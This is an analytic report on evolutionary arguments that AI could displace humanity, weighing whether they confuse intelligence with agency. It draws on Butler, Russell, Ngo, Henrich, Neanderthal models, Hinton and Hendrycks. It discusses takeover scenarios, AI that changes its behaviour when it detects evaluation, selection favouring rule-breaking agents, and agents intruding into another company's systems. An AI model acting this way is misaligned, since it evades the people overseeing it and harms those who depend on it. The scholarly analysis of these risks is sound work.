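# Evolutionary arguments about AI succession, and whether they confuse intelligence with agency

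## The argument and its terms

Evolutionary arguments about AI succession use the history or theory of biological evolution to support the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) may take over humanity's dominant position on Earth. In its shortest form, the argument is that humans dominate other species because they are the most intelligent, AI may become more intelligent than humans, and so humans may lose their position.

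The first line is easy to grant. *The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, criticises one evolutionary argument about AI at length but agrees that intelligence explains human dominance. People and their livestock make up more than 96 percent of the mass of all mammals. Humans are not especially strong or fast, except at endurance running, and they owe their dominance to intelligence, particularly the collective intelligence of many minds working together. Boudry and Friederich also see no reason why the human brain, with its limited speed and memory, should be the best possible. As of December 2026, AI systems work on research mathematics in large teams. Lo and Zhao (2026) note in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, reported running roughly 10,000 AI agents at once that September on the Navier–Stokes problem,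 one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In a test of capabilities the same year, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an intrusion into the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

The argument first infers that a system more intelligent than humans would be able to displace them, and then that it would do so. The first inference needs some support, because power also depends on what a system has access to. A brilliant program on a disconnected computer, for example, could not displace anyone. The inference is still plausible, because skill at planning and persuasion helps a system gain access to money, machines and allies.

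The step from "able" to "will" requires a premise about goals, namely that the AI would pursue ends that conflict with ours, or would at least behave as if it did. A locksmith is able to rob most of the houses on a street, but whether he does depends on what he wants. Boudry and Friederich state the premise explicitly when they write that meeting a superior intelligence would bode ill for us if it had a "human-like desire for domination and acquisition of resources". Critics complain that many warnings omit this condition and treat greater intelligence as though it brought such drives with it. In this report, that criticism is called the conflation objection.

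People in this debate often leave premises unstated. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyze the arguments behind 1,943 conclusions about AI that guests reached on the Lex Fridman podcast. For 76 percent of the conclusions, the speaker left at least one premise unstated. Speakers omitted about a third of their causal premises and about 40 percent of their definitions. The models reconstructed the missing premises, and human coders checked them for a sample of thirty speakers, so the exact figures deserve some caution. On existential risk, the two camps disagreed mainly about forecasts and causal claims, and the link from intelligence to domination is a causal claim.

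### Intelligence, agency and succession

In this report, intelligence means the ability to solve problems, predict and plan across many domains, whatever purpose the ability serves. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) looked for common features in more than 70 proposed definitions, by the count in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition includes an agent and its goals, but it doesn't supply the missing premise, because it measures how well a system reaches its goals and leaves open what those goals are. Other definitions don't mention an agent, such as "the ability to solve hard problems", which Legg and Hutter quote in *Universal Intelligence* (2007).

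Agency is the pursuit of goals over time, including without being asked. Philosophers also use wider and narrower notions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry defines an agent, in the most general sense, as a being with the capacity to act. The standard theory ties action to intention, but beings that cannot form intentions also seem capable of genuine agency.

In this report, a goal is a state that a system works towards and tries to return to after a disturbance. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, contrasts a ball, which travels wherever someone pushes it and does not come back on its own, with a thirsty animal, which will travel far to find a water hole.

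Some goals are a system's own and others come from outside. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, compares a language model with a person who reads out a misleading script. The listener is deceived, but the plan to deceive came from the script. Similarly, when a prompt tells a model to play a ruthless trader, the ruthlessness belongs to the role and does not prove that the model already had such an aim, though its behaviour can still do harm. The line between a system's own goals and borrowed ones is not sharp, since an employee takes most of the day's goals from an employer and may pursue them for decades.

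A system can have much more intelligence than agency, or the reverse. A chess program can beat any human player but can do nothing else. It pursues checkmate during a game, but it does not seek another opponent when the game ends. A chatbot has far wider abilities, but after answering a question it does nothing until the next message arrives. A bacterium has next to no ability to solve problems other than finding sugar, yet it pursues sugar all its life without instruction. It swims straight for a moment, then tumbles into a random new direction, and it reaches the source because it tumbles less often while the sugar is getting stronger. (Anyone who reserves agency for intentional action will deny that the bacterium has it.) Humans have both intelligence and agency, and because they are the only highly intelligent creatures we know well, it is easy to suppose that the two belong together.

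Developers can give the model behind a chatbot tools and a task that lasts for days, and let it act repeatedly on the results of its earlier actions. The model then shows much more agency, though it is no more intelligent than before. The fact that a chatbot waits for its next message is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would behave when used in another way.

Succession is the passing of humanity's dominant position on Earth to AI systems, whether by force, competition or consent. It does not require human extinction. Its premises depend on how it happens. Taking power by force requires AI systems with goals and enough agency to pursue them against resistance. Competition requires less. If systems that spread at human expense outlast systems that do not, humans could lose their position without any AI having sought to rule. Consent requires people to hand over their position,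 perhaps one convenient decision at a time.

### Natural selection

The route by competition depends on natural selection, which is change in a population because heritable variants survive and reproduce at different rates. The biologist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's idea to three conditions:

- variation: the individuals in a population differ in form or behaviour;
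- differential fitness: individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates;
- heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in fitness, so that the offspring of successful parents tend to be successful too.

While the three hold, the population evolves.

The medium ground finches on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major show all of them at work. The biologists Grant and Grant began studying the island's finches in 1973 and, four years later, saw a drought kill 85 percent of the medium ground finches, as they describe in *Evolution of Darwin's finches*. The birds varied in beak size, and those with large beaks survived more often because they could crack the big, hard seeds that remained. Their chicks, hatched in 1978, also had large beaks. Beaks in the recovered population were on average 4 percent deeper, as Zimmer (2008) reports in *A Career Among The Finches*.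 In 1982 and 1983, heavy rains came, vines smothered the plants that bore the hard seeds, and small seeds became plentiful. Selection now favored small beaks, and the average beak shrank by 2.5 percent.

Lewontin stressed how little his conditions require. They specify no mechanism of inheritance, so traits can be passed on through genes or culture. Nor do they require scarcity. If two bacterial strains grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster will take over. He also reported experiments in which the biologist Spiegelman and his colleagues let bare RNA molecules copy themselves in a test tube with the help of an enzyme. When the researchers added a substance that hinders copying, ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took only 2.0, so the mutant spread, although the molecules had no desire to multiply. In the debate about AI, "selfish" often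 means only this kind of tendency to spread or preserve oneself at the expense of others, whether or not one intends to.

The theory can apply to software only because it is so general, but that generality also limits what it can predict. From Lewontin's conditions we can infer that a population will change, but not which traits will spread. That depends on what the environment rewards, as with the finches and their seeds. Somebody could therefore agree that AI systems evolve and still expect them to evolve towards helpfulness.

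### Four uses of evolution

Writers on AI put evolution to at least four uses, and evidence that supports one of them may have no bearing on another.

Evolution can serve as a precedent, based on what happened to other species once a more intelligent one appeared. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's "gorilla problem" is an example. Because this argument depends only on the outcome, it would be no weaker if no AI system ever reproduced.

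Evolution can also serve as a mechanism in these arguments, which then claim that selection will act on AI systems themselves. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has made the best-known case that it will, and that the resulting systems will be selfish. Anyone making this claim has to specify what counts as an organism and what counts as reproduction. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) offers one set of definitions. The organism is a whole trained model. Reproduction is making new models from old ones, for example by further training or by teaching a new model to imitate an existing one. Mutations are changes to the design or the training data, and fitness is performance on benchmarks. A lineage is a series of systems in which each inherits weights (the numbers that a network learns), code or design from earlier ones.

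In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), AI systems design their own successors, but humans still do the selecting at first, by deciding which lineages receive computing power.

Boudry and Friederich reject the older idea that evolution progresses from the simple to the complex, with AI as the next step. They consider this an outdated picture of natural selection. The finch example supports them, since a process that enlarges beaks in one decade and shrinks them in the next has no fixed direction. A related but more careful idea draws on what biologists call "major transitions", in which formerly separate units combine into a new kind of individual, as single cells once did in the first animals. Some authors now ask whether humans and AI could go through something similar. Their question is about how two kinds of thing come to depend on each other, and it doesn't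 assume that evolution is progress.

Lastly, natural selection serves as a model of training. Selection in effect scored animals on survival and reproduction, and this produced animals with aims of their own, such as quenching thirst. Heylighen explains this using what the psychologist Donald Campbell called "vicarious selectors". The sense of taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a bitter berry before its poison can kill the animal. Training also scores behaviour and adjusts what produces it, so it too could build inner aims into a system, perhaps not the ones its designers intended. Heylighen concludes the opposite about chatbots, whose goals he thinks come from the user's prompt.

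Training differs from selection among AI systems, though the two are easy to confuse. A single training run changes the weights of one model in small steps. *Task Ecologies* classes this as development, more like the growth of one animal than the evolution of a population, and reserves the word "selection" for what happens among finished models and their lineages. Because of this distinction, a reply to concerns about selection may not answer concerns about training. If developers perfectly controlled which models anyone copies, the argument from selection would lose much of its force, but the worry that training gives models unwanted goals would remain as strong.

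### From Butler to the present

People began comparing machines with species soon after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. In July 1860 the botanist Asa Gray asked readers of *The Atlantic* to imagine boats that could have offspring, with owners keeping the best and letting the rest go out of use. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of the idea of self-reproducing machines, makes clear that Gray only wanted to explain Darwin's theory. In 1863 Samuel Butler, a young sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, forecast that machines would succeed humans.

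Butler published his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, in June 1863 under the pen name Cellarius. He asked what creature would follow man "in the supremacy of the earth" and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He argued that humans were giving machines ever more power to regulate themselves, and that this power would one day be to machines what intellect had been to the human race. He expected that man would then be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man.

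Butler imagined machines free of jealousy, greed and ambition. In his scheme, "subservience to the use of man" shaped them, as natural selection shapes animals. Humans lose their place without being conquered, because at every step it suits them to build a better machine and look after it. His argument for succession therefore hardly relies on machine agency, and the charge of confusing intelligence with a will to dominate would not apply to it.

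He also thought that the machines would treat us kindly. We generally treat our horses and cattle well, he reasoned, and the machines would depend on us as we depend on the lower animals, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and bring their young into the world. He thought this dependence would last only until the machines' "reproductive organs" had developed, and he said it was in our interest to develop them. The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine immediately. Commentators still disagree about whether Butler meant to support Darwin's theory or criticise it.

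Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) is darker in tone, and its machines live as parasites on people who prefer comfort to higher things. Around 1867 the economist Alfred Marshall had described a thinking machine that makes slightly varying copies of itself, so that natural selection would be "in full operation" among them. In 1879 George Eliot wrote of a planet left to machines with no consciousness.

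The mathematician Alan Turing made the comparison with animals on BBC radio in 1951. He said that a machine might come to think more intelligently than we do, and likened the humiliation to losing our place to the pig or the rat, though he thought the danger from machines was much closer. In another talk that year, he said he expected machines to take control at some stage and referred his audience to *Erewhon*.

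Forty years later, according to Lo and Zhao, the researchers Farmer and Belin argued that early artificial life-forms still needed humans to reproduce, that later ones might not, and that people should act early to shape how they evolved. Lo and Zhao, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, have since turned Butler's remark about kindness into a mathematical model. In the model, even when AI depends on humans, AI lineages that help humans gain an advantage only if people direct their own help, such as restoring systems after a failure, towards the lineages that helped them. The advantage lasts only as long as AI cannot restore the systems itself.

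## The comparison with humans and other species

The best-known version of the species comparison is the gorilla problem, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell set out in *Human Compatible* (2019). About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans. Russell writes that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". He asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines.

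Russell doesn't treat the comparison as a proof. He says the thought of a smarter machine gives people a "queasy feeling", and that if they knew only that a takeover was possible, the only plausible response would be to curtail the research. He doubts that a ban would work, so he looks for the reason why better AI might be bad for us, and he finds it in the objectives people give machines. In a *New York Times* article that The Lowdown Blog (2019) quotes, he writes that machines, unlike humans, "have no objectives of their own". People supply the objectives, and they may leave out something they care about. In one of the book's examples, people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It develops a catalyst that works, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone slowly suffocates.

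After comparing humans with gorillas, Russell claims that if a superintelligent machine has a goal that conflicts with yours, the machine's goal will prevail. This claim depends on the machine having such a goal, so he isn't confusing intelligence with a will to dominate. He doesn't expect anybody to give a machine the purpose of taking over the world.

### The premises about goals

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo calls the same line of thought the "second species" argument, because humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, breaks it into four premises. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's.) He argues that, unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that all of these will turn out true:

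1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned with ours, which means that they aim at outcomes we would not want and compete with what we do want.
4. Such AIs would gain control of humanity's future.

Intelligence appears only in the first premise. The second adds agency and the third adds conflict, and Ngo gives separate reasons for each. He expects agency because many training environments reward the pursuit of goals, and because those goals will sometimes grow in scope. He expects conflict because human desires are complex and developers have poor tools for shaping an AI's goals. He thinks the fourth premise, about power, depends on how fast AI develops, how well people can see what the systems are doing, how tightly people constrain the systems, and how well humans cooperate.

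In his conclusion, Ngo ranks the premises by his confidence in each, given the ones before it. He is surest of the first, then the fourth, then the third, and least sure of the second. The chance that all four hold is the product

P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3),

where the bar means "given". Ngo attaches no numbers, but suppose the four factors were 0.9, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, which at least respects his ranking. The product is about 0.22. A reader who took the two premises about goals for granted would arrive at 0.72 instead. Ngo also concedes that his arguments about goals may lean too much on treating AI as though it were human, though he sees no clear way to reason about generally intelligent systems without doing some of that.

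AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, an entry in a wiki that collects arguments about existential risk ("x-risk"), presents a version that omits goals. It runs roughly as follows. Humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities. If another "species" with better abilities appears, humans will therefore lose control of the future, and the future will lose most of its value. AI will be that species. Because this argument has no premise about what the AI would be trying to do, the conflation objection applies to it in full. The claim about lost value also needs another premise, since a successor might conceivably use the future well.

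The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom the wiki quotes, calls the short version "very far from airtight logic" and says he often uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the risk. Still, it describes something that happened, so nobody can dismiss it as science fiction, and it corrects the common idea that a takeover would require hatred. People who clear a forest for farmland don't hate the gorillas in it. They want the land, and the gorillas cannot stop them or bargain with them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, also on the wiki's page, uses the comparison to answer people who would simply switch a dangerous machine off. He says chimpanzees and Neanderthals had reasons to switch humanity off but did not manage it, because humans anticipate threats and plan around them.

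Comparisons with other animals are weaker. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) describes an accidental bite from his pet rabbit that needed only a bandage. A tiger's bite would have killed him, and he thinks that with AI we will all be "sleeping next to a tiger" for the rest of our lives. His example doesn't depend on malice, since the rabbit was only trying to move a towel. But rabbits and tigers both act without anyone asking them to, so the comparison assumes that AI will have agency.

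### What human dominance rests on

The comparison's biological premise is that humans control other species because they are more intelligent. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich accepts that humans dominate other species but disputes the usual explanation. The central claim of his book *The Secret of Our Success*, quoted in Darwinian Business' *Collective Brains* (2016), is that our technology and ecological success come from "our collective brains operating over generations" rather than from the inventive power of individual brains.

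Part of Henrich's case compares people with chimpanzees. Collins (2016), in *Henrich's The Secret of Our Success*, recounts that when researchers flash ten digits on a screen and then cover them, a trained chimpanzee will often recall their order better than a human does. Chimpanzees also do well at matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. They can settle faster than people on the strategy that game theory predicts. But they lack our capacity for learning from others. According to Kay (2018), in *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich argues that this is why adult chimpanzees measure no more intelligent than young ones, while most human adults differ greatly from children. Collins doubts that chimpanzees match humans in raw brain power, and a few laboratory tasks, one of them with a specially trained animal, are weak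 evidence that they do.

The better evidence comes from people who lose touch with a culture. Henrich discusses lost European explorers, who had normal human brains but often could not feed themselves in places where local people had lived for thousands of years. He also discusses the Tasmanians, who lost contact with the mainland when rising seas flooded the Bass Strait about 12,000 years ago, and over time lost some of their know-how. The proposed explanation is that most people who copy a difficult skill do it slightly worse than their teacher, while a few, by luck or talent, do it better. A large, connected population produces enough of these improvements to make up for the losses, but a small, isolated one may not, so it can lose a technology without anyone becoming less intelligent.

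In an article, Henrich warns against explaining human uniqueness by "magic bullets" such as language, tools, cooperation or rationality. He looks to genetic and cultural evolution working together to explain where these came from.

If he is right, the relevant contest is between AI systems and a whole civilisation, so a machine that surpasses any single human has not yet surpassed what dominates the Earth. The computer scientist Toby Walsh makes a similar point in a 2025 article on the Australian Computer Society's website. He writes that no one person knows how to build a nuclear power station but people collectively do, and that this collective intelligence far exceeds any individual's.

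That changes the species comparison more than it refutes it, because learning well from others is itself a mental ability, so dominance still requires intelligence. If dominance comes from accumulated knowledge, greater intelligence should make little difference until a species is intelligent enough to accumulate knowledge. This answers an objection on the AI Impacts wiki that elephants are far more intelligent than moths but have not clearly dominated them in any sense.

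AI systems can copy, share and accumulate knowledge, in some respects better than people can. A surgeon needs years to pass on even part of her skill, whereas an engineer can duplicate everything a trained model has learned by copying a file. Language models also start with much of humanity's written culture, because developers train them on it. Ngo considers replication, cultural learning and recursive improvement (AIs improving the way AIs learn) important in the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. *Distilled—AGI Safety from First Principles*, a summary of his report, describes a possible "AI culture" that would raise the systems' collective intelligence as human culture raised ours, but calls the argument for it vague.

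This reply has two difficulties. As Smith noted in February 2026, AI still lacked long-term memory and could not learn as it worked, so what one copy discovers on a job does not automatically reach the others. Somebody has to save it in shared notes or train the next model on it. A thousand identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes, whereas Henrich's mechanism depends on people who do things differently. These look like engineering problems, and developers, who already run thousands of agents on a single task, have strong commercial reasons to solve them. Henrich's evidence therefore means that AI would have to outdo a society, not just outthink a person, but it gives no reason to believe that AI cannot do this.

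### The Neanderthals

Gorillas and humans differ in so many ways that it is hard to say what intelligence contributed. Neanderthals are a closer comparison because they made tools, hunted in groups and lived much like the modern humans who came out of Africa. They had vanished by about 38,000 years ago. If modern humans' greater intelligence explains that outcome, a modest lead was enough to drive a capable species to extinction. But in several models, Neanderthals could have died out without modern humans having any such lead.

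Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, simulated two regions: Africa, with only modern humans, and Europe (including the Levant), initially with only Neanderthals. Each region holds a fixed number of bands. At every step, one randomly chosen band dies out, and a copy of another random band from the same region takes over its territory. Occasionally a band from Africa arrives in Europe and can fill a vacancy. Neither species has any advantage in gaining or keeping territory.

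Modern humans always win under these rules because more of their bands arrive even if those in Europe die out, whereas Neanderthals cannot return once their last band dies out. The number of Neanderthal bands follows a random walk that ends only when it reaches zero. Kolodny and Feldman ran 500 simulations for each population size and found that the time to full replacement grows roughly with the square of the number of bands that Europe can support. When they also let Neanderthals migrate to Africa, modern humans were still extremely likely to win if the population was small in Europe and larger in Africa.

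They then asked whether the model fits the archaeological record, assuming the two species overlapped for 12,000 years. For 5,000 people in bands of 50, they would reject it only if a territory changed hands less than about once every 500 years (a chance of 5 percent or lower per generation). Estimates for recent traditional societies range from 2 to 30 percent. The bottom of that range would count against the model, but the estimates come from larger, settled groups that lived mostly by farming, so it is hard to know how well they apply to Ice Age hunters.

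Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, left competition with modern humans out altogether. They gave simulated Neanderthals the birth and death rates of modern hunter-gatherers, started with populations of 50 to 5,000, and followed each for 10,000 years, ten times per setting. With as many harmful genes as modern humans carry, inbreeding by itself threatened only the groups of 50. Allee effects did far more damage. These are the troubles that come with being few, such as a shortage of mates or of helpers in a hunt, and the model covers those that reduce breeding. It makes the share of women who give birth in a given year

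E = p₀ × N / (N + A),

where N is the population size, p₀ is the share without any such troubles and A measures how severe they are. With p₀ at 0.33, a woman has a child every three years. For a population of 1,000, all ten runs ended in extinction once A reached 301. This lowers the share to 0.33 × 1,000 / 1,301, or about 0.25, which is one child every four years. Intervals among actual hunter-gatherers range from 2.3 to 5.4 years, so the fatal change is well within what is normal for humans. Another model, in *Living on the edge* (2019), was just as sensitive to infant deaths. A drop of less than 1.5 percent in the survival of the youngest children led to extinction within 2,000 years.

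Small numbers alone don't easily explain when the Neanderthals disappeared. Genetic estimates cited by Vaesen and colleagues put their effective population, roughly the number of breeding individuals, at no more than 3,000 to 3,900 from about 400,000 years ago until shortly before their extinction, yet they died out only after modern humans moved in. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that the newcomers may have split the Neanderthals into smaller and more isolated groups, which would have worsened every problem of a small population even without competition for food. On that account, modern humans helped cause the extinction but didn't need to be more intelligent than the Neanderthals to do so.

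Work since then has not settled the matter. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (2025) adds another explanation that doesn't require modern humans to have been more intelligent. In its model, small groups of modern humans repeatedly joined Neanderthal communities and had children there. Because modern humans were ten to a hundred times more numerous, Neanderthal ancestry thinned out until no separate population remained. Other studies give competition a larger role. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* (2025) reports that the territory suitable for Neanderthals held steady or grew while their numbers shrank. It proposes that the presence of modern humans alone may have kept them out of the best places, but notes that nobody has substantiated direct confrontations between the two. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history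 of Late Neanderthals* (2026) finds that the effective population fell rapidly after about 45,000 years ago and reached its lowest point around 42,000 years ago. This does not rule out random drift, because many of Kolodny and Feldman's simulations also end in a steep decline. The genetic study also notes that the habitat available to Neanderthals was smallest towards the end of their existence.

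Even evidence of competition would not show that the winner was more intelligent, since a species can win through numbers, diet or birth rate. *Contextualizing wild cereal harvesting at Middle Palaeolithic Ghar-e Boof* (2024) credits new technologies and the development of symbolism with part of modern humans' expansion, but only in passing, and it cites work against the old idea that Neanderthals died out because of a poorer diet. The Neanderthal case is too uncertain to support the claim that a more intelligent species displaces a less intelligent one. It is little reassurance about AI, though, because in Kolodny and Feldman's model rivals no more intelligent than a population replace it through continual arrivals, and copies of a program are very easy to produce in great numbers.

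### When the less intelligent party is in control

If greater intelligence usually brought control, less intelligent things should rarely control more intelligent ones. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Las Vegas that "the only model we have" of this is a mother controlled by her baby (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He expects capable AI to seek survival and control unless something restrains it. He said of AI, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," and he wants developers to build in the equivalent of a maternal instinct.

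According to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), Hinton told a science festival in Tenerife in October 2026 that a mother is far more capable than her child, but its crying can determine what she does because her instinct drives her to respond. To the objection that a superintelligent system would rewrite its own code and delete the instinct, he replied that a mother may long to sleep while her baby cries, but she would not want to lose the instinct because she knows the baby would suffer. In a Toronto talk the same year, covered in BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, he called the proposal the best he could do so far.

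In Hinton's example, a newborn cannot plan or outwit anyone, but it gets its way because of what its mother wants. The difference in intelligence hardly matters. Hinton is among the people most worried about AI, yet his example supports what critics of the species comparison say about the importance of goals. It also shows how limited this kind of control is. A baby can get its mother to feed it at night, but it has no say in where the family lives or what work she does. If AI systems looked after humanity in this way, people might be safe and comfortable, but humanity would still have lost its dominant position.

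It's also unclear how anyone would build such a disposition. Mothers come from a long line of animals whose young died if nobody cared for them, and AI has no such history. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, doubts that human mothers have the instinct as Hinton imagines it. She notes that many women don't bond with their infants immediately, and research continues to find that mothers often learn the attachment over time. This makes "instinct" a questionable word, but it may be less of a problem for the proposal, since AI systems learn nearly everything they do.

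Hinton's "only" is too strong. He had earlier spoken of "very few examples", and Walsh, quoting that remark, gives two: babies and presidents of the United States, who are not smarter than all the citizens they govern. But the gap in ability between presidents and citizens is small, and a president's authority depends on courts, officials and soldiers who go along with it, each partly because the others do. People could try to place AI systems under similar institutions. But if every official were an AI that worked a thousand times faster than the president and understood each file better, the president would soon be approving whatever the officials submitted.

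Parasites are a more striking exception, because many of them have no brains. A fungus of the genus *Ophiocordyceps* makes an infected ant climb a plant and clamp its jaws onto it, then grows out of the ant's body and drops its spores on the ground below. The single-celled *Toxoplasma gondii* makes rats and mice less afraid of cats, in whose intestines it reproduces. These parasites control far more intelligent animals by altering the parts of the body that produce behaviour. But they adapted to their hosts over a very long time through natural selection, and each can make its host do only a few things. Humans, the most intelligent hosts, have also been the best at getting rid of their parasites.

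People will not have millions of years to adapt to AI, as parasites have had to adapt to their hosts, but they have the advantage of building the AI themselves. Developers can inspect a model's internals and retrain it, at least while they understand some of what they find. Hinton doubts that this will last long. He said in Tenerife that it will become increasingly hard to see what the systems do internally, especially if they move to more efficient languages that humans cannot follow. He also warned of a "Volkswagen effect", named after the carmaker that cheated on emissions tests, in which a system detects that it is being evaluated and changes its behaviour to pass.

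Wheat, cattle and chickens are far more numerous under human rule than they would be in the wild because they are useful to us. Humans might do well in the same limited sense if they made themselves useful to AI. Hinton told his audience in Tenerife that we think ourselves more intelligent than chickens and therefore grant them no rights. Being useful also protects a species only until something better replaces it. Farmers kept few draught horses once they had tractors. These cases are evidence against the claim that a dominant species wipes out the rest, but not against succession, since none of the useful species is in charge.

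### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to an earlier step in the comparison. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate capability, roughly what a system can do, from power, roughly how far it can change the world around it. They expect capability to keep rising without any obvious limit. Power also depends on access to money, machinery and people, and on legal permission, all of which human institutions can withhold.

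They also draw on history. People today have much the same brains as people had before farming, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Compared with their distant ancestors, they are already "superintelligent". This agrees with Henrich, and it means the comparison with gorillas should include the tools and institutions people can use. Gorillas faced humans with only their own bodies and wits, whereas people will face advanced AI with the help of other AI, courts, security teams and off switches.

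Narayanan and Kapoor think that writers who fear superintelligence are too pessimistic about limiting the power of capable systems, and so rely on making powerful systems benevolent. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit that power through audits, monitoring, fail-safes and narrow permissions. Walsh is relaxed about superintelligence for similar reasons, as long as nobody gives it agency over things like power grids, and he points to existing safeguards around critical infrastructure and DNA synthesis.

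The distinction between capability and power is a good one, and the short species comparison ignores it. But the two are not independent. A system that plans well, writes persuasively and finds flaws in software has the skills people use to gain access. The intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's live systems is a small example of capability leading to access. Bostrom's remark about the off switch also applies, because a safeguard that works against a careless system may fail against one that can anticipate it.

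People also give AI systems power voluntarily. Walsh finds it especially troubling that companies such as OpenAI are now selling agents that act in the world, and Russell describes a story by the physicist Max Tegmark in which a machine gradually takes over the economy and politics while almost nobody notices. A company that tightly controls its AI may lose customers to one that does not. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a poorly controlled system makes too many costly mistakes to be good business. Which of these pressures is stronger depends on how companies and governments behave, so the comparison with gorillas does not help settle the question.

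### One dominant species

Human dominance is also recent. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) argues that people judge a species' success by its technology and control over the environment, which general intelligence produces, and he proposes judging it by how long the lineage lasts instead. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, horseshoe crabs for about 450 million, and cyanobacteria for at least 2.7 billion. Mass extinctions have not favored intelligent species, and humans may destroy themselves with their inventions. Persistence is the wrong measure for succession, since horseshoe crabs have outlasted most other lineages without gaining control over anything. But Klotz is right that the case for intelligence relies on a single species over a very short time.

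The human case proves that an intelligent species can come to dominate the others, but one case is a poor basis for estimating how likely that is. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Laplace estimates the chance of another success after s successes in n trials as (s + 1) / (n + 2). If humans are the only trial, the estimate is 2/3. If we add nine other clever lineages, such as elephants, dolphins and crows, none of which dominates the planet, it falls to 2/12, or 1/6. Defenders of the comparison will object that those animals never reached the level of intelligence that matters. Critics will reply that we only know where that level is by looking at humans, the species that did come to dominate.

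Humans also acquired skilled hands, language, long childhoods and a habit of cooperating with strangers along with intelligence, and a single case is not enough to separate the effects of these traits. Klotz cites a study in which bird species with relatively larger brains had lower death rates, so intelligence seems to help other animals survive, but this does not show that it lets them dominate other species. Ngo writes that human success also took a "relentless drive to survive and thrive", without which we would have got nowhere. Natural selection has produced that drive in every animal, including gorillas, chickens and horseshoe crabs. Comparisons between species can therefore show what extra intelligence does for a creature that already has goals, but not what it would do in a system that has none.

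## The argument that competition breeds selfish AI

Animals owe their drive to survive to natural selection, so selection among AI systems might produce something similar in them. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, turns this idea into an argument with four steps:

1. AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, so AI systems will evolve.
2. Competition among companies and states weakens human control over which systems spread.
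3. Selection of this kind tends to produce selfish behaviour.
4. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish.

Hendrycks presents the conclusion as likely, not certain. He admits that nobody knows how future AI will work, but he doesn't think this rules out prediction. Astronomers predicted eclipses before they fully understood gravity, and biologists developed the theory of evolution long before they knew about DNA. He thinks we can similarly predict some of AI's traits from the pressures on the people who build and use it.

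The argument requires many competing systems. If one careful laboratory built the only advanced AI and sold it cheaply enough to discourage rivals, its researchers' intentions would determine what AI was like. Hendrycks considers this scenario far too optimistic, and so far he has been right, since several companies sell competing models and anyone can download others.

### Lewontin's conditions in the AI market

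AI systems vary because their users want different things. A hospital, an army and an advertising agency will each adapt a model to its own work. Groups of different systems also tend to make better decisions than a single system, just as a farmer who plants several varieties of seed is less likely to lose the whole crop to one disease.

Hendrycks calls the heredity condition "retention" and thinks AI meets it easily. Developers copy models, build new versions from old ones and imitate their rivals. Even a model that they train from scratch reuses designs and data that worked before. He supports this with the Price equation, a general description of how a trait changes in a population. When successors resemble their predecessors on average, the equation reduces to

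Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where z is the trait, w is the number of successors that an individual leaves, a bar marks an average and Δ marks the change over one round. The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more successors.

Suppose that half of all AI agents are willing to break a certain rule (z = 1) and half are not (z = 0), and that companies make 1.05 copies of each rule-breaker for every copy of a rule-follower. The covariance is 0.0125 and the average w is 1.025, so the rule-breakers' share rises by about 1.2 percentage points, to 51.2 percent. After fifty rounds it reaches 92 percent. In animals, fifty generations can take centuries. Hendrycks stresses that the number of generations is what matters, and software can go through them very quickly.

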